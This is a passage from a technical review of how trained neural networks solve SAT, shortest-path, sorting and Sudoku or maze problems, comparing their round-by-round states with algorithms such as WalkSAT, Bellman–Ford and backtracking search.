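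After round 1, this assignment is exactly the majority vote, which makes a variable true if it occurs more often unnegated than negated. The network's structure largely determines this result. All literals start in the same state, all clauses start in the same state, and every clause has three literals, so after one round a literal's state can depend only on how many clauses contain it. This would also hold for an untrained network, so training only had to put the frequent literals on the "true" side.

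The majority vote is nonetheless a useful start. A formula with 1,500 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable has 6,150 clauses. A random assignment violates one in eight, or about 770. By a rough calculation, the majority vote violates only about 350.

By round 30 at the latest, Shoham and colleagues could also read support from the states. Literals with no support lie near zero on the main direction, and those with more support lie further out. From then on, fewer than two variables change value per round on average, and the ones that change lie near zero. This looks like WalkSAT with a preference for low support. Shoham and colleagues summarized it as a short algorithm that starts from the majority vote, works out the support during the first 30 rounds, and then flips one variable at a time. They say the algorithm captures the guiding principles but does not mirror the network exactly.

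The evidence that the network uses support is mostly correlational. In successful runs, 76% of literals with a support of one lay in the expected range, compared with 60% in failed runs that ended near a solution and 43% in failed runs that ended far from a solution. Poor encoding of support could cause the failures, but a run that went wrong for another reason might also have disordered states.

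A formula's backbone is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In one experiment, Shoham and colleagues took formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses and added one clause that contradicted three backbone variables. The states of those three variables moved into the zero-support region. When the researchers chose variables outside the backbone, nothing noticeable happened. They judged this by eye from 100 plots. The network responds to a single clause among 15,001 by changing the states of the backbone variables it contradicts, but the experiment doesn't show which calculation produces the response.

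They also trained a much simpler network to imitate NeuroSAT's states. They write that it solved formulas equally well, but in their appendix it solved 16% of random formulas at 4.25 clauses per variable, while the original solved 43%. So the simpler network reproduced the code for support but not all of the solving ability.

Timing is another difficulty, because NeuroSAT's training used 26 rounds and the stage that resembles WalkSAT begins after round 30. Before that, tens of variables change value in each round while the assignment gets closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues make no claim about what guides these changes. Their account therefore leaves most of the procedure unexplained for runs of the length used in training, although the later stage may begin sooner on small formulas.

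### Violated clauses, round by round

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, compared several designs and training goals on formulas with 40 variables. For the design closest to NeuroSAT, the results were:

| Training goal | Satisfiable formulas solved | Violated clauses left, all formulas |
|---|---|---|
| yes/no answer | 59%, by clustering | 1.96 |
| match a stored solution | 57% | 1.82 |
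| satisfy the clauses, without labels | 62% | 0.81 |

Random assignments violate about 21 clauses. Half the test formulas are unsatisfiable, so every assignment to them violates at least one clause, and the lowest possible average is 0.5. The network therefore gets most of the way from 21 to 0.5, even though it was trained only on yes/no labels for whole formulas.

They also counted the violated clauses after each round for a different network, which has one node per variable instead of two and was trained to output an assignment. During training, a solver looked for the solution nearest to the network's current prediction and used it as the target, so that the network wasn't penalized for finding a valid solution other than a stored one.

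In that network, the number of violated clauses falls steeply in the first rounds and more slowly afterwards. In some runs, especially on unsatisfiable formulas, this number temporarily rises again. Among the satisfiable 40-variable formulas the network solved, half needed 13 rounds or fewer.

Mojžíšek and colleagues interpret this as continuous optimization similar to semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima, but their network does get stuck in them, and different starting states can lead to different solutions.

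The falling count is direct evidence of gradual improvement, but they trained this network's head to give assignments, so some improvement over the rounds is expected. The count can't simply replace the missing curve for a network trained on yes/no labels. For networks trained on those labels, they report that the states form two clusters, from which they could recover assignments.

### Do the accounts conflict?

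They agree that the states contain an assignment that improves over the rounds, but they seem to conflict on how it improves. Semidefinite relaxation moves all the vectors a little at a time, while WalkSAT changes one truth value at a time.

A network could do both local search and continuous optimization. A variable's state can move gradually while its truth value changes only when the state crosses the boundary between the two groups. If most variables have settled and a few are still near the boundary, a continuous process will also produce only one or two flips per round. So Shoham and colleagues' flip counts don't rule out continuous optimization, and a rising semidefinite objective doesn't rule out local search.

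The studies also used different networks on different formulas. Shoham and colleagues studied the original network on large formulas with three literals per clause. Hůla and colleagues ran their main test on a smaller, retrained network, using clauses of two literals. Mojžíšek and colleagues took their round-by-round counts from a network trained on assignments. Perhaps all three accounts are roughly right about the network they describe.

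To distinguish WalkSAT-like search from steady ascent on an objective, one would need to examine individual flips in the same network. WalkSAT flips only variables in violated clauses, and the basic version may make the assignment worse. An optimizer that always goes uphill is not limited to those variables, and its objective should not fall. For each flip, one could record whether the variable was in a violated clause and how the objective changed. Counting violated clauses would not be enough, because the count can rise even while a continuous objective improves.

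A third possible procedure is the search used by the best classical solvers, which set variables one by one, back up when they reach a contradiction, and add a new clause to avoid repeating the mistake. *G4SATBench* (2023) reports tests of networks on formulas that already included these learned clauses. The results suggest that the networks don't learn this search on their own, whether they train on yes/no answers or on assignments. Extra training meant to teach it helped only a little.

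### Why the output stays flat

Selsam and colleagues doubted whether NeuroSAT held any useful information before it found a solution. In their plots of the states of a 40-variable formula, literals that end up true are mixed with those that end up false until the jump. The plots are consistent with the later findings, because they colour each literal by its final value, and a partial solution that differs from the final one in many variables would also look mixed. They also show only two dimensions of the states.

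The training pairs give a good reason why the output would not follow the partial solution. The unsatisfiable problem in each pair was satisfiable until its last clause was added, so some assignment violates only that clause. An assignment that satisfies 199 of 200 clauses is therefore possible for both problems and is almost no evidence of which one the network has received. The output can stay flat while the number of violated clauses falls from 21 to 1, then jump when it reaches 0, because only an assignment that satisfies every clause shows that the problem is satisfiable.

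The loss also helps explain the value at which the output stays flat. Of every 200 test formulas, half of them satisfiable, the network answers "unsatisfiable" for 96 unsatisfiable ones and 27 satisfiable ones. If it can tell only whether it has found a solution, the output that minimizes the loss on these 123 formulas is a 22% probability (27/123) that the formula is satisfiable, which corresponds to a mean vote of about −1.3. This is consistent with the mild "unsatisfiable" in the vote maps. A firm "unsatisfiable" would require evidence that no solution exists, which a search for solutions doesn't provide.

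Some newer designs build a similar effect into the output. In the satisfiability version of Salvatori and colleagues' network, one head gives each clause c a score $q_c$ and combines the scores of all |C| clauses as

$$q = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_c e^{-q_c}\Big).$$

The lowest scores largely determine q. Suppose there are 200 clauses, each with a score of 10 if satisfied and −10 if not. Then q is −7.7 with 20 violated clauses, −4.7 with one, and 10 with none. An output of this form would look flat and then jump even if the assignment improved steadily.

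The network therefore completes a solution in the round where the jump occurs, but it may have been searching since round 1. One can see the search by decoding the states after every round and plotting the number of violated clauses below the votes. None of the three later studies shows this plot for a yes/no network on formulas of the size it was trained on.

### Where these solvers stand

Classical local search remains ahead. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the number of clauses per variable up to which each method still solves very large random formulas:

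| Method | Three literals per clause | Four literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| limit of satisfiability | 4.267 | 9.931 |

Focused Metropolis search is closely related to WalkSAT. It also picks a random variable from a random violated clause, but if flipping that variable would increase the number of violated clauses, it does so only with a certain probability. On formulas with 1,024 variables and three literals per clause, focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds on average and NeuroSAT took 14.6. If NeuroSAT has learned a form of local search, it is slow by this measure, because every round sends messages along every edge even when only one or two variables change.

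These figures are for a version of NeuroSAT that Skenderi and colleagues trained without labels to output satisfying assignments. When they trained it on stored solutions instead, it did much worse. The original yes/no network also seems to reach its limit at about the same point. Shoham and colleagues decoded solutions for all their random formulas with up to 3.8 clauses per variable, but for only 67% of those with 4.0.

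## Shortest paths: comparing each round with a known algorithm

Networks trained on shortest paths often give accurate final answers but make intermediate predictions that differ from Bellman–Ford's. Comparing the two round by round needs care because Bellman–Ford itself sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### Distances, pointers and hints

With $d_v$ for the provisional distance of node v and w(u, v) for the length of an edge, the Bellman–Ford update is

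$$d_v^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(t)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(t)} + w(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

The algorithm also keeps a pointer from each node to the neighbour that gave the smallest total. Following the pointers back to the start gives the route, so most studies score a network on the pointers it predicts.

Aggregating messages with a minimum matches this update. Many networks use a maximum instead, which is equivalent if the messages are negated. Sums and means mix good routes with bad ones. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on graphs with 20 nodes and tested them on graphs with 100. The network using a maximum predicted 89% of the final pointers correctly, compared with 44% for the mean and 37% for the sum.

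They trained these networks to reproduce the algorithm's values after every round. Such training values are now called hints, and the loss has a term for each round:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_t L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

Veličković and colleagues also trained a version directly on the pointers, without any intermediate values. These are the shares of correct pointers for the two versions:

| Training | 20 nodes, average over rounds | 20 nodes, last round | 100 nodes, average over rounds | 100 nodes, last round |
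|---|---|---|---|---|
| with intermediate values | 97.1% | 96.8% | 90.9% | 88.8% |
| without | 79.0% | 95.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% |

On graphs of the training size, the two versions' final answers are almost equally accurate, but the version without intermediate values agrees with Bellman–Ford much less often in the intermediate rounds. So a network can give good final answers without producing the algorithm's intermediate ones.

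Hints helped on the larger graphs here, but later results are less favourable. *CLRS* is a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms with hints for each. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that hints mostly lowered accuracy on its out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ from the training data. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) measured 90.1% accuracy on Bellman–Ford without hints and 86.6% with them, although the second figure pools runs with slightly different settings. Their hint-trained networks predicted the algorithm's values well only in the early rounds. Accuracy was also not strongly related to how closely a network followed the algorithm.

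Sorting is a more extreme case. Insertion sort puts one number at a time into its place. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard network on insertion sort with hints and applied the output head after every round. Of 64 lists of 16 numbers, 32 were already sorted in the output after round 4, while insertion sort needed 14 or 15 steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that the output head isn't normally used so early, and that an early solution can't be used to identify the procedure that produced it.

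There is a fairly simple way to be that fast. In CLRS, each number must point to the one before it in sorted order, the largest number smaller than itself. Every node in this network receives messages from all the others, so a single round that takes a maximum over those messages could be enough in principle. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, found that a network trained on insertion sort without hints settled almost all its pointers in the first few rounds. The hint-trained network kept some of the sequential order, but its intermediate pointers were poorly related to its final output.

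The output head can also carry out part of the algorithm. In the network of Veličković and colleagues, the head scores each edge using the states at both ends and the edge's length, so it can make the last comparison between neighbours. Saldyt and Kambhampati also found a surprising amount of computation in the output layers of their networks. A pointer read after round 3 may therefore reflect three rounds of message passing plus one more comparison, and is worth checking against steps 2 and 4 of the algorithm as well as step 3.

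### A network close to Bellman–Ford

Mirjanić and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They simplified a standard network until its only nonlinear operation was the maximum over messages, and trained it with hints. It got about 93% of the pointers right. They then compared its final pointers with those of the true algorithm and of three faulty versions:

- Greedy-Ford compares only the length of the last edge and ignores the distance before it.
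- Decay-Ford multiplies distances by a constant.
- Noisy-Ford adds a little noise to the distances.

The network's pointers were close to those of every version except Greedy-Ford, and closest to those of the true algorithm. This is good evidence against the greedy shortcut, but weaker evidence against noise. Suppose the network were a noisy Bellman–Ford with 7% of its pointers wrong, and Noisy-Ford also got 7% wrong, at unrelated nodes. The network would agree with the true algorithm on 93% of nodes and with Noisy-Ford on only about 87%, so it would look closest to the true algorithm even though it was noisy.

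The pattern of errors fits noise fairly well. Nearly all the wrong final pointers had been right in some earlier round. Mirjanić and colleagues show an example with ten nodes, from a more elaborate network. After four rounds, all the nodes reached so far had the right pointer. In the fifth round, which was needed to reach one more node, the network also changed three right pointers to wrong ones. Each time, the competing routes had similar predicted lengths (1.69 and 1.60, 1.41 and 1.45, 1.79 and 1.71). All the errors they looked at were of this type.

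They also forced the network to run for fewer or more rounds than the algorithm needs. Stopping early reduced accuracy a lot. They take this as a sign that the network processes each new node in the same round as Bellman–Ford. But stopping early would reduce the accuracy of any procedure that passes information along the edges, because information from the start node would not yet have reached the distant nodes.

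Running the network for extra rounds reduced accuracy less, but this result is more informative. Bellman–Ford has reached a fixed point by then, whereas the network's states still changed slightly in late rounds and some of its answers got worse.

### When Bellman–Ford changes a right answer

Mirjanić and colleagues contrast the network's late errors with the true algorithm, which they say never changes a correct output. This is true for distances, because the algorithm's estimates never rise and never fall below the true distance.

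It isn't true for pointers. Take a graph with a start s and these one-way edges:

| Edge | Length | Edge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to b | 0.5 | a2 to c | 0.15 |
| b to c | 0.1 | s to d1 | 0.1 |
| s to a1 | 0.2 | d1 to d2 | 0.1 |
| a1 to a2 | 0.2 | d2 to b | 0.1 |

Bellman–Ford gives the following distances and pointers for b and c:

| After round | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, from s | not reached |
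| 2 | 0.5, from s | 0.6, from b |
| 3 | 0.3, from d2 | 0.55, from a2 |
| 4 | 0.3, from d2 | 0.4, from b |

The pointer at c is right after round 2, wrong after round 3 and right again after round 4. The shortest route to c does end with the edge from b, but the pointer was right in round 2 by luck, because the algorithm had found only the slow way to b. In round 3 the route through a2 was better than any found so far, and in round 4 the algorithm found the route to c that uses the faster way to b. The result is the same if every edge can be used in both directions.

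This suggests a more precise rule. If the shortest route to a node has k edges, the node's distance and pointer are final from round k on (ignoring ties between equally short routes). Before round k, the pointer can change from right to wrong, but only in a round when the distance falls.

| Change at a node | Possible in Bellman–Ford? |
|---|---|
| distance falls towards the true value | yes |
| distance rises, or falls below the true value | no |
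| right pointer becomes wrong as the distance falls | yes, before round k |
| pointer changes while the distance stays the same | no |
| pointer is wrong after the last round | no |

A network's distances are approximate, so tiny rises don't count for much. A clear rise does.

By this rule, all the wrong final pointers that Mirjanić and colleagues found are departures from the algorithm. It is less certain that the network had found the shortest route to those nodes and then lost it, because some of the earlier pointers may have been right by chance, like the one at c in round 2. Counting only pointers that were right in round k or later would settle this.

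A network that followed Bellman–Ford exactly but one round late would also produce such errors. It would stop with c pointing to a2, having been right earlier. An extra round would then correct the error, but extra rounds made the network worse overall, so a delay can't be the main cause.

The same graph can also provide evidence in favour of Bellman–Ford. Both algorithms end with every pointer correct, so the final answer can't distinguish them. But Greedy-Ford never points c to a2, because the edge from a2 is longer than the edge from b. A network that points c to b, then wrongly to a2, then back to b is therefore not using the greedy rule.

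### Disturbing the states

To see what the states contain, Mirjanić and colleagues reduced each graph's states in each round to one vector of 128 numbers by taking the maximum over nodes. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation across graphs and rounds, compared with 2.3% if the variation had been spread evenly across all 128. Most of the variation came from changes between one round and the next.

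They also made groups of graphs on which Bellman–Ford takes exactly the same decisions. This uses a trick called reweighting, which gives each node v an arbitrary number h(v) and changes the edge lengths to

$$\hat w(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v).$$

In the graph above, giving b the number 0.05 and all other nodes 0 shortens the edges into b by 0.05 and lengthens the edge out of b by 0.05. Once b is reached, its distance in every round is 0.05 lower than with the original edge lengths. Neither c's distances nor any pointers change.

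The states of such a group formed a cluster, and each cluster stretched mainly in one direction. If that direction had nothing to do with running the algorithm, disturbing it should do no harm. The researchers tested this by changing the states during a run, using the main direction of the closest cluster:

| Change to the states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 93.58% |
| noise in a random direction | 93.17% |
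| noise in the cluster's main direction | 88.55% |
| cluster's main direction removed | 63.46% |
| only the cluster's main direction kept | 71.74% |

The network evidently uses the information along this direction. This makes sense because graphs in a cluster have the same pointers but different distances, and the network needs distances for its next comparison. The direction may well encode some of those distances.

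The evidence supports little beyond that. The accuracies for the two noise tests vary by 4 to 6 points, about as much as they differ from each other. In a control, removing the average direction of all clusters lowered accuracy to 5.20%, so the damage from removal isn't specific to the closest cluster. Removing a random direction would be a fairer comparison than adding noise to one.

### Close routes and the softmax remedy

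Mirjanić and colleagues blame the errors between similar routes on the maximum. During training, only the largest message receives a correction. If the network picks the wrong one of two nearly equal messages, the other gets no signal that it should have won. Their remedy is to replace the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest messages:

$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_{ji}/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_{ki}/T}}\, m_{ji}$$

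With T = 0.01, as in their tests, two routes of length 0.40 and 0.41 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so training adjusts both. For routes of length 0.40 and 0.50, the second route's weight is below 0.0001, so the result is practically the same as with a maximum.

On CLRS, softmax beat the baseline on 15 of 30 algorithms, as expected by chance. The paper notes that its changes gave the best result on most algorithms, 19 of the 30, but it compared three modified versions (softmax, a second remedy called decay, and both together) with one baseline. If all four versions were equally good, one of the modified versions would come first on 22 or 23 algorithms by chance.

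For Bellman–Ford itself, accuracy rose from 98.68% to 98.80%, well within the variation between runs. Sorting also depends on comparing similar values, yet softmax did worse than the baseline on insertion sort, bubble sort and heapsort, and better only on quicksort. The benchmark therefore does little to support the diagnosis, and the step-by-step example supports it better because it shows the errors occurring where routes are close.

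The simplified network also failed on distances longer than those in its training graphs. Every node with a predicted distance above 1.5 had a wrong pointer. On sparser graphs, where routes are longer, accuracy fell from 93% to 87%, and shortening all edges restored it. Softmax raised accuracy on these sparse graphs to 96.5%, but this large gain could come from better handling of long distances rather than of routes with similar lengths.

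Shortening all edges by the same factor leaves every Bellman–Ford decision unchanged, so it can help separate errors caused by long distances from errors caused by routes of similar length. The errors from long distances should disappear, but the others should remain or become more common because the differences between routes shrink too.

### When a round is a step

Training does produce Bellman–Ford under the right conditions. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks that aggregate with a minimum and are trained with a penalty for each nonzero weight. They proved that if such a network gets close enough to the lowest possible loss on a small set of graphs, it must carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size. Each layer in these networks has its own weights, so a layer takes the place of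 a round.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) repeated this training for two steps, scored each of the network's 18,240 connections by how much it contributed to the output, and recovered the ten-weight circuit that the theory predicts. When they trained a network to also report which nodes are reachable, it based that answer on the shortest-path distance, so its reachability output would be poor evidence of whether it had learned a separate search.

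Even a network that runs Bellman–Ford can have misleading intermediate values. In the trained network of Nerem and colleagues, the first layer produces the distances multiplied by a factor a, and the second layer divides by a. If a is 2, a distance of 0.3 appears as 0.6 after the first layer. Someone who read 0.6 as the distance would think the second layer corrected an overestimate, when it only removed the scaling. Allowing for a constant factor before comparing distances avoids this mistake.

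The proof also covers networks with more layers than steps. In these networks, some layers can pass the distances on without performing a step, so layer 3 may not correspond to step 3.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees. For K steps of Bellman–Ford, the guarantee requires only K + 1 training graphs, each a simple path. If a network with K layers comes within ε of the lowest possible loss, its error for a distance x is at most ε(x + 1). The paper's more general theory also covers a shortened version of PageRank, which ranks web pages, and some problems solved by dynamic programming. Ordinary message passing can't compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all nodes.

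A message-passing network can't compute shortest paths unless the input marks the starting node. In tests on graphs with 64 nodes, the error was 0.97 without the mark and under 0.004 with it, and it stayed that low on graphs with 1,024 nodes. The theorem assumes a low loss and doesn't show that ordinary training will reach one. It also limits the error only after the last step, so the intermediate values still need checking.

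One can also design the network so that each round matches a step of the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this for insertion sort by forcing each node into one of six predefined roles after every round and supplying the result of each comparison. After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network sorted every test list of 128 numbers. But without additional training on when to stop moving a number, it sorted no lists, even those of length 16.

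At the other extreme, a network can execute an algorithm exactly but take many rounds for each step. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can learn to do this for Bellman–Ford with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes extremely wide networks, limited numerical precision and a limit on the number of neighbours per node. Each round performs only a small operation on bits, and the bound on the number of rounds grows at least with the square of the number of nodes, whereas Bellman–Ford itself needs at most one step fewer than there are nodes. The experiments cover only a simpler task, passing a message through a graph, because testing Bellman–Ford required too much computation.

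Such a network would match Bellman–Ford poorly if one compared round 3 with step 3, even though it makes no mistakes. For these networks, the order of the changes is a better test than their timing. In the example graph, the pointer at c should go from b to a2 and back to b, however many rounds that takes.

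## Sudoku and mazes: search, or repeated guessing?

A network that solves Sudokus produces a whole board after every round, so one can watch individual digits change. A digit that changes and later changes back looks like a solver undoing a bad guess. In 2025 the developers of one such network described its Sudoku runs roughly this way. Studies from 2026 give several reasons to doubt that description, but their alternative, repeated guessing, rules out less than it seems to.

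### A board after every round

The network is a recurrent transformer, which applies the same transformer layers again and again. Its nodes are the cells of the puzzle, 81 for a Sudoku and 900 for a 30×30 maze, and attention passes the messages between them. From its state, each cell i computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors of length d. It then receives

$$m_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

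The values are the messages, and the weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much each one counts.

Every cell receives messages from every other cell in every layer, so the distance between cells can't explain why a digit changes late. The network must therefore also learn which cells share a row or lie next to each other in a maze.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built their network, HRM, from two transformers of four layers each. One updates a low-level state $z_L$ and the other a high-level state $z_H$. With x for the encoded puzzle, the updates are

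$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L).$$

In each round, which the HRM papers call a segment, the released version makes two low-level updates and then one high-level update, and repeats this sequence once. A round contains 24 layers of attention. A linear output head then computes a probability for each digit in each cell from $z_H$, and the decoded board shows the most probable digit in each cell. A separate trained output determines when to stop, after at most 16 rounds.

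HRM was trained on 1,000 puzzles per task, plus rearranged copies of the Sudoku puzzles. The loss compares the board with the finished solution after every round, as in the recurrent relational network of Palm and colleagues. But HRM's training treats the state from the previous round as fixed, so no correction flows back to earlier rounds. Each round therefore learns to turn whatever state it receives into the complete solution, and gets no credit for preparing the next round, for example by trying out a digit to see where it leads.

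### The first reading of the boards

Wang and colleagues decoded boards after every low-level update, more often than once per round, by running the high-level module one extra time and decoding the result. HRM doesn't make this extra pass in a normal run, so the boards aren't quite its own intermediate predictions.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports that in mazes, HRM "appears to initially explore several potential paths simultaneously", then drop blocked or inefficient routes and refine an outline of the solution. In Sudoku, the strategy "resembles a depth-first search approach", with backtracking at dead ends. The paper says that "a definitive answer" about which algorithms HRM implements "lies beyond our current scope". But two sentences after its hedged description of Sudoku, it contrasts Sudoku with another task and says, without a hedge, that Sudoku "involves frequent backtracking".

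In backtracking, as *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes it for Sudoku, the solver picks the cell with the fewest candidates, guesses a digit, and rolls back if it reaches a contradiction. Rolling back removes the guess and every digit that followed from it, but keeps the earlier digits.

The puzzles come from Sudoku-Extreme, on which a fast classical solver backtracks 22 times per puzzle on average. A network may reach the solution in some other way, so the solver's backtracking can suggest this reading but doesn't establish it.

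### The case for guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM round by round. On the hard test puzzles, the board never changed once it was correct. They then made very easy puzzles by blanking one row or one cell of a finished board, and on these HRM was stable only about 75% of the time. In some runs it had the correct board for two rounds and then changed it to an incorrect one. In a few it never got the single missing digit right. HRM can also overwrite the given digits, because nothing in its design forces it to keep them.

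A backtracking solver fills a single blank immediately, so HRM has not learned a procedure that works on every Sudoku. Ren and Liu blame the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles and gave HRM little practice at leaving a nearly finished board alone. When they added an easier copy of each puzzle, with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The instability is therefore poor evidence about what HRM does on the hard puzzles it was trained on.

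The main evidence for guessing comes from the hard puzzles. Averaged over the test set, the loss falls smoothly from round to round. But in a single run, it falls quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many rounds, and then either drops to zero almost at once or never does. The states also stay in one region before they jump to the solution. In some failed runs, they settle at a false fixed point, where the board is wrong.

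For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many different states around a false fixed point and the true one. From starts nearer the true one, it reached the solution in one or two rounds. From starts nearer the false one, it got stuck for many rounds or for good. They also measured how badly a board breaks the rules by counting repeated digits:

$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\big),$$

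where u runs over all rows, columns and boxes. The false fixed point looked like a shallow local minimum of E, since moving from it towards the solution first raised E slightly. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes this quantity.

Finally, they gave HRM more attempts at each puzzle. One method used ten versions of the network saved at different times in training. Another made nine copies of the puzzle with the digits relabelled, for example with every 3 and 8 swapped. They then chose the answer by a vote among the runs that halted within the limit.

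| Attempts | Original training | With easier copies in training |
|---|---|---|
| single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu argue that someone who works through a problem carefully gains less from extra attempts than someone who guesses. They conclude that HRM appears to be guessing.

### Does the evidence exclude search?

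The sudden drop in the loss does not distinguish search from repeated guessing, because the error of a backtracking search would also plateau and then drop. If the search makes a wrong guess early on, it fills many other cells with digits that follow from the mistake. The board stays far from the solution until the search withdraws that guess, after which the search can quickly fill in the correct digits.

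The gain from extra attempts doesn't rule out search either. Relabelling the digits changes the order in which a simple solver tries them, so the same puzzle might take ten guesses in one version and a thousand in another. If the number of steps is limited, trying ten versions gives the solver more chances to finish. People restart randomized classical solvers for the same reason.

The attempts are also far from independent. If each run independently had a 55% chance of solving any puzzle, at least one of the ten runs would succeed on 99.97% of puzzles, but the relabelled runs reached only 73.2% with voting. Voting may have discarded some correct answers, but HRM probably fails certain puzzles under almost any labelling.

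The false fixed points are better evidence. A depth-first search never settles on a board that breaks the rules, because it either moves on or proves that the puzzle has no solution. A local search, which works on a full board, can get stuck on such a board. Ren and Liu use "guessing" to mean settling into the first fixed point reached, which is compatible with local search. Their results are therefore evidence against systematic search with backtracking, but not against search in general.

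### Longer runs and near misses

Newer work has mostly moved to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler relative of HRM. *Less is More* (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that updates both states, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 87%. It also decoded both states for one puzzle. The high-level state gave a recognizable board, but the paper reports that the low-level state makes no sense until the network has used it to update the high-level state.

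*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran trained TRMs for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16, on 1,000 puzzles from a list of especially hard ones. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%. It rose from 74.4% to 91.9% in a second version that replaces attention with another way of mixing the cells. In the first version, half of the late solutions came after round 62. Of the 875 puzzles that version solved at some point, 859 stayed solved, and the other 16 went wrong for a while but recovered.

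Many runs that look trapped after 16 rounds are therefore unfinished. This fits poorly with *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a 2026 workshop paper which reports that failed TRM runs plateau at stable attractors with a high loss. According to *Resample the Answer* (2026), that paper attributes the failures to the starting answer rather than to a lack of depth. Both explanations could be partly right, since a better start may lead to a solution that the original run would have reached only after hundreds of rounds. A flat loss also doesn't mean the state has stopped changing. In the runs that Krishna and colleagues never saw reach a solution, the states were still changing a lot at round 512.

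Random noise also helps runs escape from wrong attractors. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds it to the state in every round. Multiple attempts remain common. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) notes that several earlier models reached their highest accuracies with many parallel runs, while its own results come from single runs.

A network can also seem to backtrack without keeping any record of its guesses. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a different recurrent network for each task, starting each one from many states. Slow runs lingered near saddle points, states that attract a run from most directions but push it away along a few. Decoding these states gave almost correct answers, which were routes into dead ends in mazes and boards with repeated digits in Sudoku.

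A maze with two open routes illustrates their explanation. Adding a wall to one route leaves a single solution, but the blocked route can still attract a run, which approaches it, slows down and eventually moves away. On the decoded boards, this would look like a solver walking into a dead end and turning back.

Lai and colleagues watched such saddles form in a small transformer that they trained to solve systems of linear equations. Early in training, the wrong answers were stable fixed points. After about 150,000 training steps these points became unstable, so runs could leave them, and the network began to find correct solutions.

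### Changing the states

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (May 2026), Miyanishi and Morimura found that the boards decoded from the first round already contained much of the solution, and they took this as a reason to intervene at that point. They call these boards observational because a board doesn't show which cells influence later updates.

To measure that influence, they added random noise to one cell's state and recorded how much every cell's state changed as a result. They used 30 Sudokus and 50 mazes for each model. The figures are for the high-level state:

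| | Share of the change close to the disturbed cell | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku (same 3×3 box) | 37% | 11% |
| TRM, Sudoku (same 3×3 box) | 19% | 11% |
| HRM, maze (up to one step along the path) | 37% | 3% |
| TRM, maze (up to one step along the path) | 58% | 3% |

In every comparison, the effects of noise were at least as local in the high-level state as in the low-level one. This counts against the simple picture in which the high-level state holds a global plan and the low-level state handles details. But the shares are somewhat inflated because they include the disturbed cell itself, where part of the noise may have remained. For Sudoku, "close" also leaves out the 12 cells that share a row or column with the disturbed cell but lie in other boxes. The experiment shows how far a disturbance spreads but doesn't show whether the network ever withdraws a guess.

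Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on HRM's whole states in September 2026. They set a state to zero, froze it, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle. Without any intervention, HRM got about 80% of Sudoku cells right, counting the given ones. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
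|---|---|---|
| set to zero in every round | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| set to zero in round 16 only | −26.0 | less than 1 point lost |
| frozen from round 2 on | −9.1 | almost none |
| replaced in round 5 | −60.6 | −2.3 |
| replaced in round 16 | −66.7 | −0.1 |

For Sudoku, the high-level state evidently carries the provisional solution, and HRM can rebuild the low-level state if that state is lost once. Setting either state to zero in every round gives an accuracy of about 62%, close to that of a transformer without recurrence. So HRM needs both states to make progress from one round to the next.

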